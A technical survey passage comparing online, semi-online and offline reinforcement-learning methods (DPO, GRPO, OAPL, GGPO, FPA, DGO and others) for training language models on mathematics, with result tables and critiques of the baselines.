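Early semi-online training used a few long rounds. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions per problem. The researchers formed 10 pairs of correct and wrong solutions per problem, then trained the model for at most 5,000 updates with the DPO loss plus an imitation term on the correct solution. The resulting model wrote the solutions for the next round.

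Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after the first round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three. The first round produced two thirds of the total gain, and the first two together produced 86%. The last gain of 0.5 points means little because it is smaller than the test's standard error, which is about 1.1 points at this accuracy.

To test whether the later gains came from extra training data instead of newer answers, Pang and colleagues ran a single round with twice as many pairs. It reached 74.8%, against 78.0% for two rounds. Doubling the data added 1.7 points to the single round and the same to pure imitation, which rose from 65.2% to 66.9%.

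This is a reasonable control but a weak one. The team doubled the data by making 20 pairs per problem instead of 10, apparently from the same 30 solutions, so many of the added pairs must have reused solutions. The team also replaced DPO's reference model with the latest model each round, so the answers were not the only thing that changed. The choice of loss mattered too. One round of plain DPO, without the imitation term, reached only 61.8%, which is 11 points lower than one round with the term. That gap is more than twice the gain from the second round. Iterative DPO also did less well in the later comparison by Xiong and colleagues.

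### Refreshing every 10 or 100 updates

Several thousand updates is a long time to go without new answers, and Lanchantin and colleagues tried much shorter intervals in the mathematics half of their study. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems, after removing proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems. About 260,000 problems remained, and they held out 1,980 of these as a test set. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 50 answers per problem.

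| | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO's improvement over the starting model was 56% of online DPO's on MATH-500 ($6.3/11.3$), 44% on NuminaMath and 55% on AMC23. Semi-online DPO, with samples refreshed every 100 updates, roughly matched online DPO's improvement on all three tests.

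The differences among the refreshed runs are too small to rank them. The reported standard errors on MATH-500 are 1.1 to 1.3 points, so scores of 58.9 and 57.2 are compatible with equal accuracy. These standard errors reflect only the randomness of the test answers, and repeated training runs would probably differ by more. The evidence for a gap between offline and semi-online training is much stronger. On NuminaMath the gap is 2.9 points, about four times its standard error.

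Refreshing the samples every 100 updates is still fairly frequent. Each update used 64 problems, so this schedule means about 40 refreshes in one pass through the data. On mathematics, the team tested no interval between 100 updates and never refreshing, and accuracy must start to drop somewhere in that range. They ran GRPO only with fresh answers, so the table can't show how lag affects GRPO.

The runs also differed in their reference model, which makes the gap harder to interpret. Offline DPO kept the starting model as its reference throughout, while the semi-online and online DPO runs replaced the reference whenever they refreshed the generating model. This matters because DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers. A new reference resets both log-ratios to zero and restores the full weight, so the model can keep changing. Lanchantin and colleagues did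 not include the obvious control, an offline run that keeps the stored answers but replaces the reference every 100 updates. In their chat experiments, however, every DPO run kept a fixed reference, and the runs with refreshed samples still clearly beat the offline run, so the reference probably does not explain the whole gap on mathematics.

The team replaced the reference model because, when they kept it fixed in online DPO on mathematics, the answers sometimes collapsed to a few words and accuracy fell. They trace this to the starting model, whose shorter answers were more often correct, so that training on pairs of correct and wrong answers also favoured short answers. Faster training made the collapse more likely.

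DPO runs also diverged suddenly because of how Adam, the standard optimiser, handles small gradients. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size plus a small constant $\varepsilon$. If a gradient is typically around $10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, Adam takes a nearly full-sized step, even though such a small gradient may be mostly noise. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, the step is about 1% of that size. The team used the larger value on mathematics and found training more stable, but slower unless they also raised the learning rate or loosened the limit on gradient size.

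### What sampling costs, and what lag saves

Generation is slow because the model produces an answer one token at a time. At 20 milliseconds per token, an answer of 16,384 tokens takes about five and a half minutes. Training on a finished answer is faster because the hardware can process all its tokens at once. Extra GPUs let the model generate more answers in parallel, but they do much less to speed up any single answer, and a batch is complete only when its longest answer is finished.

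The share of compute that goes to generating samples depends on the task. Khatri and colleagues used four fifths of their GPUs for generation. Lanchantin and colleagues used only 8 GPUs for generation and 32 for training, probably in part because they capped answers at 2,048 tokens. Generation can take especially long when a model works with external tools. In *Prosperity before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) give the example of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, where a single run can take more than 100 minutes and more than 80 rounds of interaction, even with a small batch.

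Lag saves time by letting generation and training happen at the same time. Suppose one group of GPUs takes four minutes to generate a batch and another takes one minute to train on it. If they alternate, each update takes five minutes and one group is always idle. If the generators start the next batch while the learner is still training, each update takes four minutes, and this requires a lag of only one update.

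A longer lag between generating answers and training on them helps when answers vary a lot in length, because the learner can train on the finished answers while the slower ones complete. If each update takes a minute, an answer to a software task that takes 100 minutes is already 100 updates old when it is finished. Refreshing less often also requires fewer transfers of the model's parameters and lets the generators work through many prompts in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to matter most for large models, though they give no timings.

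Generating answers with an older copy of the model does not by itself reduce the number of answers a run needs. Semi-online DPO that refreshes the generating model every 100 updates still uses new answers for every update. To generate fewer answers, a run has to use each one more than once.

### Correcting for old answers

GRPO's update assumes that the answers came from the current model. The textbook remedy when they did not is *importance sampling*. Let $\mu$ be the model that wrote the answers and $\pi$ the current one. For any quantity $f$,

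$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\, f(y)\right].$$

If the old model gave an answer with probability 0.1 and the current one gives it with probability 0.3, each stored copy counts three times. On average, this weighting gives exactly the same result as sampling from the current model, as long as the old model could have written everything the current one might.

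For long answers, the average is a poor guide to any actual batch, because a handful of answers determines the entire update. An answer's weight is the product of its token ratios. If the current model makes every token of a 1,000-token answer 1% more likely, the answer's weight is about 21,000. If it makes every token 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004.

The *effective sample size* measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted answers that would give an equally precise estimate. If the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the effective sample size for answers of $T$ tokens is about $e^{-\sigma^2 T}$ times the actual sample size. With $\sigma = 0.05$, that share is 8% for 1,000 tokens and practically zero for 10,000. Real token ratios aren't independent, but measurements also show a steep fall. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization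 for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) used their method to train a small model on a fixed set of answers, and the share was below 0.1% by update 160.

GRPO avoids the product by giving each token only its own ratio, $\rho$, and the clip limits the effect of extreme values. This keeps the ratios manageable but introduces an error that does not average out, because each ratio corrects for how likely its own token was but not for an older model having written the tokens before it. Lanchantin and colleagues add that the standard proof for PPO relies on a separate advantage at each step, whereas GRPO uses a single advantage for the whole answer. They left lagged GRPO out of their experiments for this reason.

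### GRPO on stale answers

Zheng and colleagues measured how lag affects GRPO by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers that waited in a queue for 0, 32, 64, 128 or 256 updates, using each answer once. With longer delays, the model learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy. Answers are older under these delays than under the same numbers in the semi-online scheme. Once a queue of 256 has filled, every answer is at least 256 updates old, while a semi-online refresh every 100 updates gives an average age of about 50.

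They then removed the clip. On answers 256 updates old, the model at first did much better than with the clip, and sometimes kept up with a model trained on fresh answers, but it later collapsed. The old answers evidently still contained most of the useful information, and the clip was discarding it. Across 90 million training tokens, they found that entropy tended to be higher where a token's ratio was further from 1. So the clip mainly removes tokens where the model has several real options, and the model can probably learn most from those.

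Their replacement, M2PO, sets one limit for the whole batch. It averages $(\log\rho)^2$ over the tokens that the clip could affect, and drops the most extreme tokens until the average falls below 0.04. This lets $\rho$ typically differ from 1 by about 20%, similar to GRPO's usual clip, but single tokens can go well beyond that. At a delay of 256 updates, M2PO cut the share of discarded tokens from 1.22% to 0.06%. Zheng and colleagues report accuracy on a par with fresh sampling for six models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

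Other groups have found the same conflict between learning from stale answers and staying stable. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), widening the permitted range of $\rho$ from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored fast early learning on stale answers, but training later collapsed. The paper traces the collapse to tokens that appear in wrong answers and are already very unlikely under the current model. Lowering their probability further has no benefit and destabilises the model. *BAPO* (2025) reports that under GRPO, entropy falls faster and clipping increases as answers become staler.

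In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), runs with different random seeds followed nearly identical curves and then all collapsed at the same batch of answers. Repeating a run with a new seed is therefore unlikely to prevent this sort of collapse.

How much lag causes harm is much less settled. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base fell when the number of updates per batch of answers rose from 4 to 16, under GRPO, DAPO and a third related method. Yet Khatri and colleagues got their best results when the learner could run up to eight updates ahead, and Zhang and Zhang saw no harm to GRPO with a lag of up to 64. The studies used different models, loss functions and settings, so a safe lag in one setup is a poor guide to what is safe in another.

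### OAPL: a loss made for old answers

Instead of repairing GRPO, one can choose a loss that doesn't need answers from the current model. DPO is such a loss, but it uses only pairs. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, propose one that uses the whole group, called OAPL. It takes DPO's objective and makes one change: the model must stay close to $\mu$, the lagged model that generated the answers, and not to a fixed starting model. The best policy $\pi^*$ therefore has the same exponential form as in the DPO derivation, with $\mu$ as the reference. In logarithms,

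$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x),$$

where $V^*(x)$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over answers from $\mu$. DPO cancels this term by comparing two answers. OAPL estimates it, which is possible because the group is a sample of answers from $\mu$. With $G$ answers,

$$\hat V(x) = \beta\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\exp(r_i/\beta).$$

The loss is then the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, with the current model in place of the ideal one:

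$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OAPL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\mu(y_i\mid x)} - \big(r_i - \hat V(x)\big)\right)^2.$$

In the running example, with 2 correct answers out of 8 and $\beta = 1$, the average of $\exp(r_i)$ is $0.25 \times 2.718 + 0.75 = 1.43$, so $\hat V = \log 1.43 = 0.357$. Each correct answer has an advantage of +0.643, and each wrong answer has one of -0.357. The loss reaches zero when the model multiplies the probability of every correct answer by $e^{0.643} = 1.90$ and that of every wrong one by $e^{-0.357} = 0.70$. The chance of a correct answer then rises from 25% to 47.5%. After a refresh, $\mu$ is the improved model and the process repeats.

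Old answers cause no bias here in principle, because the ideal policy satisfies the equation for each answer separately, whichever answers the sum contains, provided $\hat V$ is accurate. The ratio $\pi_\theta/\mu$ appears only inside a logarithm, as a quantity to fit, so it never multiplies the update. Ritter and colleagues discard all stored answers at each refresh so that a group never mixes answers from two models.

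In practice they depart from the derivation. They use $\beta = 1$ in the estimate of $V^*$ but 0.001 in the loss. The loss would then reach zero only if the log-probability of each correct answer rose by 643, which is impossible for answers that already account for a quarter of the total probability. So the model never gets near the target. Up to a constant factor, the update weights each answer's log-probability by

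$$(r_i - \hat V) - 0.001\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\mu(y_i\mid x)}.$$

A correct answer starts with weight 0.643, which falls only to 0.543 when the answer's log-probability has risen by 100. OAPL as Ritter and colleagues ran it is therefore close to an ordinary policy gradient on old answers, with a weak, gradual pull back towards the model that generated them.

The mathematics experiments used Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that already reasons at length, and the DeepScaleR problem set. OAPL refreshed its training answers every 50 updates, while GRPO, with an importance-sampling correction, used answers from a model at most one update behind. Across three runs of each method, OAPL had higher pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 on 2025 problems from three competitions, AIME, HMMT and BRUMO. Entropy collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL. OAPL also learned stably in another run that refreshed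 the answers only every 100 updates.

The result is encouraging for semi-online training but doesn't show that lag is harmless. OAPL and GRPO differ in both loss and lag, and without an OAPL run on fresh answers, we can't tell what effect the lag of 50 had. The GRPO baseline was also a plain one, with the standard clip and the averaging over answer length that Lanchantin and colleagues found less stable. Ritter and colleagues chose among four pairs of temperatures for OAPL and report no similar search for GRPO. They scored each run by its best accuracy during training, which favors erratic methods, but GRPO was the more erratic of the two, so this probably doesn't explain OAPL's lead. On code, they refreshed the answers only once, after about 400 updates.

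### Why OAPL needs two temperatures

If OAPL used 0.001 in both places, as the derivation requires, $\hat V$ in the example would be 0.9986. Correct answers would get an advantage of +0.0014, and wrong ones -0.9986. Training would consist almost entirely of making wrong answers less likely.

With fresh answers this would matter less. When the current model writes the answers, shifting all the advantages for a prompt by the same amount leaves the average update unchanged, because the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta$ average to zero over the model's own answers. Over an older model's answers they don't, so the shift changes what the model learns. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, work out the consequence. Let $w$ be the factor by which the ideal policy for such a loss multiplies an answer's probability,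 and $A$ the answer's advantage. Then

$$\log w + \tau w = A/\beta,$$

where the average advantage helps to determine the constant $\tau$. If $\tau = 0$, the factor is the exponential one from the derivation, and an answer with $A/\beta = 3$ becomes 20 times as likely. If $\tau = 1$ it becomes only 2.2 times as likely, which is safer when the estimate rests on a few old answers. If $\tau$ is negative the factor is even larger than 20, and small errors in the advantage have large effects.

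Sakhi and colleagues prove that OAPL's formula makes $\tau$ negative for any finite group with mixed rewards. A higher temperature in the estimate of $V^*$ brings the advantages closer to the plain centred values, +0.75 and -0.25, and raises $\tau$. That would explain why the mismatched temperatures work. Sakhi and colleagues instead subtract the group's mean reward and add $\beta$, a simpler remedy that guarantees that $\tau$ is at least 1.

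They tested this on Qwen3-8B with groups of four answers. At a lag of 32, OAPL collapsed when $\beta$ was small, while the modified version stayed stable for $\beta$ from 0.1 down to 0.001. At lags of 128 and 256, OAPL's entropy either collapsed or grew erratically, and its accuracy suffered. But they ran OAPL with a single temperature, which their theory predicts will fail, rather than the two that Ritter and colleagues used. Their results therefore confirm that the textbook formula is fragile but provide little evidence about how much lag the two-temperature version can tolerate.

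### How long can the interval be?

Zhang and Zhang carried out the most systematic test so far. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 8,000 updates and varied the number of updates between refreshes, $N$, from 8 to 128. Besides GRPO they ran two methods based on the same equation as OAPL. In that equation, the quantity

$$R_i = r_i - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

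is the same for all answers to a prompt once the model is ideal. There is thus no need to estimate $V^*$; it is enough to penalise differences between the $R_i$. An earlier method, AGRO, penalises their variance. Zhang and Zhang's own method, GGPO, minimises

$$\beta\log\left(\frac1G\sum_i e^{R_i/\beta}\right) - \frac1G\sum_i R_i,$$

which is zero only when all the $R_i$ are equal. At the first update GGPO is hardly different from GRPO. With their $\beta$ of 0.01, the example's correct answers get a weight of +0.375 each and the wrong ones -0.125, the same three-to-one ratio as before. The methods diverge as the model moves away from its reference.

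The table gives average accuracy in percent over five mathematics benchmarks, for three training seeds. TIS is token-level importance sampling with the ratio capped at 2.

| | Refresh every 8 updates | Refresh every 128 updates |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.6 | 39.0 |
| GRPO with TIS | – | 40.7 |
| AGRO | 45.1 | 40.9 |
| GGPO | 46.6 | 46.4 |

GGPO's score did not drop measurably, and its scores at the intermediate intervals were all within 0.3 points of these. GRPO held steady up to an interval of 64 and then lost 3.6 points. The importance-sampling correction recovered less than half of that loss. AGRO lost even more than GRPO, although it uses no importance weights and is designed to reach the same ideal policy as GGPO. Training on old answers can evidently still lower scores in practice, even when the loss function allows for them in theory.

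These results cover only one small model, come from the group that invented the winning method, and don't include OAPL. The GRPO baseline also used a KL penalty towards the starting model with a coefficient of 0.01, ten times DeepSeek's, which may have hurt its performance. This objection applies less to comparisons of the same method at different refresh intervals.

Zhang and Zhang also tested the effect of replacing the reference model separately from that of renewing the answers. They renewed the answers every 8 updates throughout and varied only how often they replaced the reference. GGPO scored 46.6% with a new reference every 160 updates, 45.0% with one every 320, and 33.0% with the original reference throughout. Without new references, AGRO dropped from 45.1% to 41.5%, while GRPO scored about 42.5% either way. The likely reason is that log-ratios to an old reference grow as the model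 changes, especially for long answers, until they outweigh the difference in reward. This strengthens the doubt about the offline DPO run of Lanchantin and colleagues, which had neither new answers nor a new reference, because some of its shortfall may be due to the old reference.

Changing the reference can't make up for a lack of new answers indefinitely, though. Zhang and Zhang trained each method for 400 updates on a fixed stock of answers, and still changed GGPO's reference every 160 updates. GGPO's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 33.0% to 59.8% in the first 240 updates and then declined. AGRO and GRPO with TIS peaked at the same point. The decline happened because the models had moved too far from the one that generated the answers. Repetition can't explain it, since each answer was used in only one update.

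## The case for training on a fixed set of answers

In Zhang and Zhang's experiment, accuracy rose for the first 240 updates on a fixed set of answers, then declined. Supporters of offline training want to stop before that decline. If a run is short and starts from a model that already solves many of the problems, the model may never change enough to make its stored answers outdated, in which case one well-chosen set of its own answers would be enough.

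### One set, many experiments

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* that training on a fixed set of answers is more stable and simpler to engineer. In online training, each update changes the answers the model learns from next, so a bad update can produce worse answers, which lead to another bad update. Small numerical differences between the generation and training software can start this cycle. A fixed set prevents it. The engineering is simpler because the machines that generate answers don't have to wait for one another or receive new parameters, and developers can use standard software for each stage.

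For a small laboratory, the most important advantage may be that stored answers can be reused. To try a new learning rate, developers only have to repeat the training, whereas online they also have to generate all the answers again. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025, since revised) reports tests of more than 30 combinations of loss and settings on one model with 4 billion parameters. Generating the answers took about an hour, and training with the paper's own method took about two. An online method needed around 17 hours to reach similar accuracy. At those rates, 30 runs would take about 61 hours with stored answers and 510 hours online.

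The same reasoning applies outside mathematics. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent, a model that searches for information over many steps. Online training is especially expensive for this kind of model. The model attempted each task several times, and another language model scored the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

### PCL-Reasoner-V1.5

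Lu and colleagues built the most prominent strong mathematics model trained this way. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 666,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of R1. For the offline stage, they chose 6,068 hard questions. DeepSeek's model had sometimes failed on these questions, and its answers to them averaged at least 32,000 tokens. The fine-tuned model then wrote eight answers to each question, 48,544 in all, and another model, Qwen3-32B, compared each answer with the reference solution.

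The team dropped every question whose eight answers were all right or all wrong, along with correct answers longer than 48,000 tokens. This left 30,215 answers, 14,512 correct and 15,703 wrong. Training ran for 800 updates of 128 answers each, using each answer about 3.4 times. An online run of the same length would have had to generate at least 102,400 answers, roughly twice as many. Any further saving must come from simpler scheduling.

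The loss is unusually plain. Let $\bar p_\theta(y)$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of answer $y$, and let $R$ be 1 for a correct answer and -1 for a wrong one. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i R_i\,\bar p_\theta(y_i).$$

The loss uses no reference model, clip or importance weight. Its gradient weights each answer's average token log-probability by $R_i\,\bar p_\theta(y_i)$. If training lowers $\bar p$ for a wrong answer from 0.8 to 0.4, that answer's weight in the gradient halves. Since $\bar p$ can't fall below zero, the loss has a floor, whereas widening the margin between the preferred and rejected answers always lowers the DPO loss a little.

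The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 32 answers per problem, and the average length of an answer in tokens.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Length, 2024 | Length, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offline stage | 85.7 | 84.2 | 22,535 | 25,993 |
| After it | 90.9 | 85.6 | 30,560 | 39,835 |

The gain on AIME 2024 is about three and a half times the error that random sampling of answers could cause, so it is probably real for those 30 problems. The gain on AIME 2025 is within that error. Answers also grew longer, by 36% and 53%, which makes the trained model more expensive to use. Accuracy improved most on answers of at least 32,000 tokens, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the model learned to sustain longer reasoning. The length filter probably didn't cause the longer answers, because it removed long correct answers but kept long wrong ones, which should favour shorter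 answers.

The paper also claims better stability and efficiency than online methods such as GRPO, but the team compared its model only with other finished models and did not train the same starting model online. One of these, Skywork-OR1-32B, from a group that used online training, scored 82.2% and 73.3% on the two tests. But the PCL model was already ahead of Skywork-OR1-32B before the offline stage began, thanks to DeepSeek's solutions. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed set can improve a very strong model by a few points, but not whether online training would have improved it more.

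Lu and colleagues concede that the best answers in the set limit what the model can learn. The model can't use one discovery to reach a harder one, as R1-Zero apparently did, and they recommend offline training mainly for refining models that are already strong. They also acknowledge the mismatch between the stored answers and the changing model, but expect it to be small because reinforcement learning tends to change only a small part of a model's parameters. They also cite evidence that importance sampling often doesn't help. This evidence is weak support because, as the previous section showed, importance sampling has problems with long answers, so its failure doesn't show that the mismatch is harmless.

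*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO, which learn from contrasts between answers, are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover everything the model might come to write. Online methods need only partial coverage, because a model that starts to produce unfamiliar answers will learn how they score. Lanchantin and colleagues found a similar gap in practice, where offline DPO gained about half as much as online DPO on mathematics.

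### Repairing the offline loss

Oh and colleagues accept that offline methods have lagged behind, but attribute this more to the loss functions than to the age of the answers. A correct and a wrong solution to the same problem often share most of their steps. Lowering the probability of the wrong solution then also lowers the probability of steps that the correct one needs, a problem called *gradient entanglement*. In a small Qwen model, they found that the updates from preferred and rejected answers opposed each other much more strongly on mathematics problems than on film reviews or chat. On mathematics, the gradients from wrong answers were also consistently larger, so they tended to dominate the combined update.

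The PCL loss limits this by giving a wrong answer less weight as the answer becomes less likely. Oh and colleagues argue that the weight shrinks too late, because by the time $\bar p$ has fallen, the shared steps have already become less likely too. When they trained with this loss for a long time, the probabilities of correct and wrong answers fell together, and accuracy dropped sharply after about 14,000 updates, so training on a fixed set evidently doesn't guarantee stability.

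Their remedy, *Future Policy Approximation* (FPA), computes the weight from an estimate of where the model is heading. For each next token it extrapolates from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ through the current one:

$$\hat\pi \propto \pi_\theta^{\,1+\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the current model, and the method reduces to the PCL loss. Suppose that there are two possible next tokens, each with probability 0.5 at the start, and that training has lowered the first to 0.4. With $\lambda = 2$, the estimate for that token is

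$$\frac{0.4^3/0.5^2}{0.4^3/0.5^2 + 0.6^3/0.5^2} = 0.23.$$

A wrong answer made up of such tokens would get a weight of 0.23, compared with 0.40 under the PCL loss, so its weight is reduced while the probability is still fairly high. For a correct answer whose tokens have risen to 0.6, the weight increases to 0.77.

The extrapolation predicts the effect of further training surprisingly well. Oh and colleagues compared a model after 5,000 updates with the same run at 20,000 updates. The KL divergence between the two was 12.69, and extrapolating from the earlier checkpoint with $\lambda = 2$ reduced it to 0.67.

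In the main experiments, each model wrote eight answers to each of about 12,000 problems from the MATH collection. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| RFT | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| PCL loss | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
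| FPA | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

On the first model, FPA kept its lead across three training runs with different seeds, averaging 50.9% against 47.0% for DPO and 46.7% for the PCL loss. Smaller updates don't explain the lead, since lowering the learning rate reduced the PCL loss's score to 42.7%. Adding a KL penalty raised that loss's score to 48.4%, the best result of any rival. Applying the extrapolated weights only to wrong answers gave a score of 47.9%, while applying them only to correct answers made the model collapse. The choice of offline loss can change the score by several points on the same stored answers, so DPO alone is a poor basis for judging all offline training.

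Oh and colleagues compared FPA with online training on only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and one benchmark, MATH-500. On two GPUs, FPA reached about 73% in three hours, including the time to generate the answers. DAPO took around 17 hours to reach the same score. GRPO and DAPO sampled eight answers per problem over 1,500 updates, with the same 2,048-token limit as the offline runs, so this comparison is fairer than most. However, they tuned the offline methods extensively and report no similar search for the online ones.

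The result is also more about speed than final accuracy. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that did best with little compute levelled off sooner, and FPA's set of answers can't grow as the model improves. That would matter for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, but may not for a group with two GPUs and a day.

### Imitation with better weights

Wrong answers cause much of this trouble, and one offline proposal almost ignores them. ICLR Blogposts' *Scaling Online RLVR Done Right with Decoupled Generation & Optimization* (2026), an article on the blog of a machine-learning conference, claims that online training can be rewritten exactly as imitation of stored answers with suitable weights. The proposal, DGO for short, starts from the same ideal policy as DPO, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. Sampling from that policy directly is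 impossible, but one can sample from the starting model and give each answer the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\beta)}{\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(r_n/\beta)},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers to the prompt. Training then imitates every answer in proportion to its weight. The weights depend only on the starting model, so they never need updating.

The experiments used $\beta = 0.1$, so $\exp(1/\beta)$ is about 22,026. In the running example, with 2 correct answers out of 8, each correct answer gets a weight of 4.0 and each wrong one gets 0.0002. If only 1 of 8 is correct, that answer gets a weight of 8, and if 7 of 8 are correct, each gets 1.14. DGO at this setting is therefore very close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), except that every problem with at least one correct answer carries the same total weight. This removes plain RFT's bias towards easy problems.

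The article describes low weights as teaching the model to avoid an answer, but no weight is ever negative, so the loss never directly lowers an answer's probability. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, every reward is zero, the average in the denominator is 1, and each answer gets a weight of 1, so the algorithm as written trains the model to imitate all eight. At the start of training this does little on average, because the answers are a fair sample of what the model already writes. Later it trains the model toward its old wrong answers on the problems it could not solve.

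The claim of exact equivalence is also too strong. The online objective minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy, while DGO minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Both are zero when the model matches $\pi^*$ perfectly, but a model trained on eight answers per problem won't. According to the article, the two objectives nearly agree when $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi^*$ are close, and they stay close because both are near the starting model. But with $\beta = 0.1$, $\pi^*$ is far from the starting model. In the example, $\pi^*$ answers correctly 99.99% of the time and the starting model 25% of the time. The total variation distance between them is about 0.75, out of a maximum of 1.

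The table compares methods on Qwen3-8B, all trained with LoRA for the same number of updates. The row labeled RFT gives results for Refit, which weights each answer by its reward.

| | GSM8K, % | Hours | MATH, % | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.7 | – | 55.8 | – |
| RFT | 89.2 | 7.0 | 58.4 | 14.3 |
| GRPO | 90.0 | 45.4 | 61.4 | 55.7 |
| DGO | 90.7 | 6.8 | 62.0 | 13.8 |

DGO scored 0.7 points higher than GRPO on GSM8K, which is less than the standard error of one score, and 0.6 points higher on MATH. It is safer to say that the two did equally well and that DGO took 75% to 85% less time. RFT's gain on MATH was 46% of GRPO's, while DGO's was slightly larger than GRPO's. If that holds up, much of the gap between rejection sampling and GRPO may come from favouring easy problems, which developers can fix without any new answers. DGO also did no more damage than GRPO on four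 tests of general knowledge and reading, although Chen and colleagues had found that training on stored answers caused more forgetting. The gains here were small, so there may have been little room for damage.

The setting favours a quick offline method. Answers could be at most 1,024 tokens long on GSM8K and 2,048 on MATH, a small fraction of the length of PCL-Reasoner's answers. Qwen3-8B started at 55.8% on MATH, slightly below the 56.8% that Oh and colleagues measured on MATH-500 for a base model half its size. Because the token limits are so tight, some of every method's gain may come from learning to finish within them.

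### A short warm-up, then a fixed set

In *How Much Online RL is Enough?*, Verma and Ravindran (2026) try to improve the stored answers instead of changing the loss. Their method, G2D, first trains a model with GRPO for $K$ updates. This warmed-up model writes eight answers to each of 1,500 problems, and each problem with both right and wrong answers supplies one pair. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on these pairs with DPO. Restarting from the original model separates the effect of better data from the effect of the warm-up on the model itself. With $K = 0$, the method is ordinary offline DPO.

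The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in percent, averaged over five seeds, and the approximate cost in GPU-hours. GRPO ran for 1,000 updates.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | GPU-hours | Llama-3.1-8B | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1 | – | 45.8 | – |
| DPO, no warm-up | 56.2 | 2.2 | 47.1 | 2.6 |
| G2D, best $K$ | 62.4 ($K=150$) | 3.8 | 49.4 ($K=500$) | 11.4 |
| GRPO, 2 answers per problem | 51.6 | 26.6 | 46.1 | 27.2 |
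| GRPO, 4 answers per problem | 53.2 | 52.2 | 47.5 | 54.2 |

According to the abstract, G2D uses about a quarter of GRPO's compute on Qwen, but by these figures it uses a seventh. An offline method that beats GRPO by nearly 11 points with so little compute would be a strong argument for fixed sets if the GRPO baseline were sound.

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists a score of 75.5% on MATH for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MATH-500 is a sample of MATH, so scores on the two should be similar. Yet Verma and Ravindran measured 49.1% on MATH-500 for the same model before further training, and even their best result is 13 points below the published score. Their test must have marked the model wrong on many problems it could have solved under other conditions.

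Lanchantin and colleagues also trained the same Llama model with GRPO, starting from a similar MATH-500 score. Their GRPO raised it from 47.4% to 58.1%, while Verma and Ravindran's gained at most 1.7 points. Lanchantin and colleagues' plain offline DPO reached 53.7%, which also beats the best G2D score. They used far more training problems and computing power, so the comparison is not between equally resourced methods. But given their results, the G2D figures don't show that a fixed set beats well-run online training.

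The reasons for the weak baseline are fairly clear. During GRPO training, Verma and Ravindran cut answers off at 384 tokens, so correct solutions that ran longer often counted as wrong. They allowed 512 tokens for Qwen and 896 for Llama when collecting the pairs for DPO. They suspect this difference weakened the baseline, and present the results as evidence about training on a tight budget. Groups of two answers are also wasteful. At a success rate of 40%, only 48% of such groups contain both a right and a wrong answer, compared with 98% of groups of eight.

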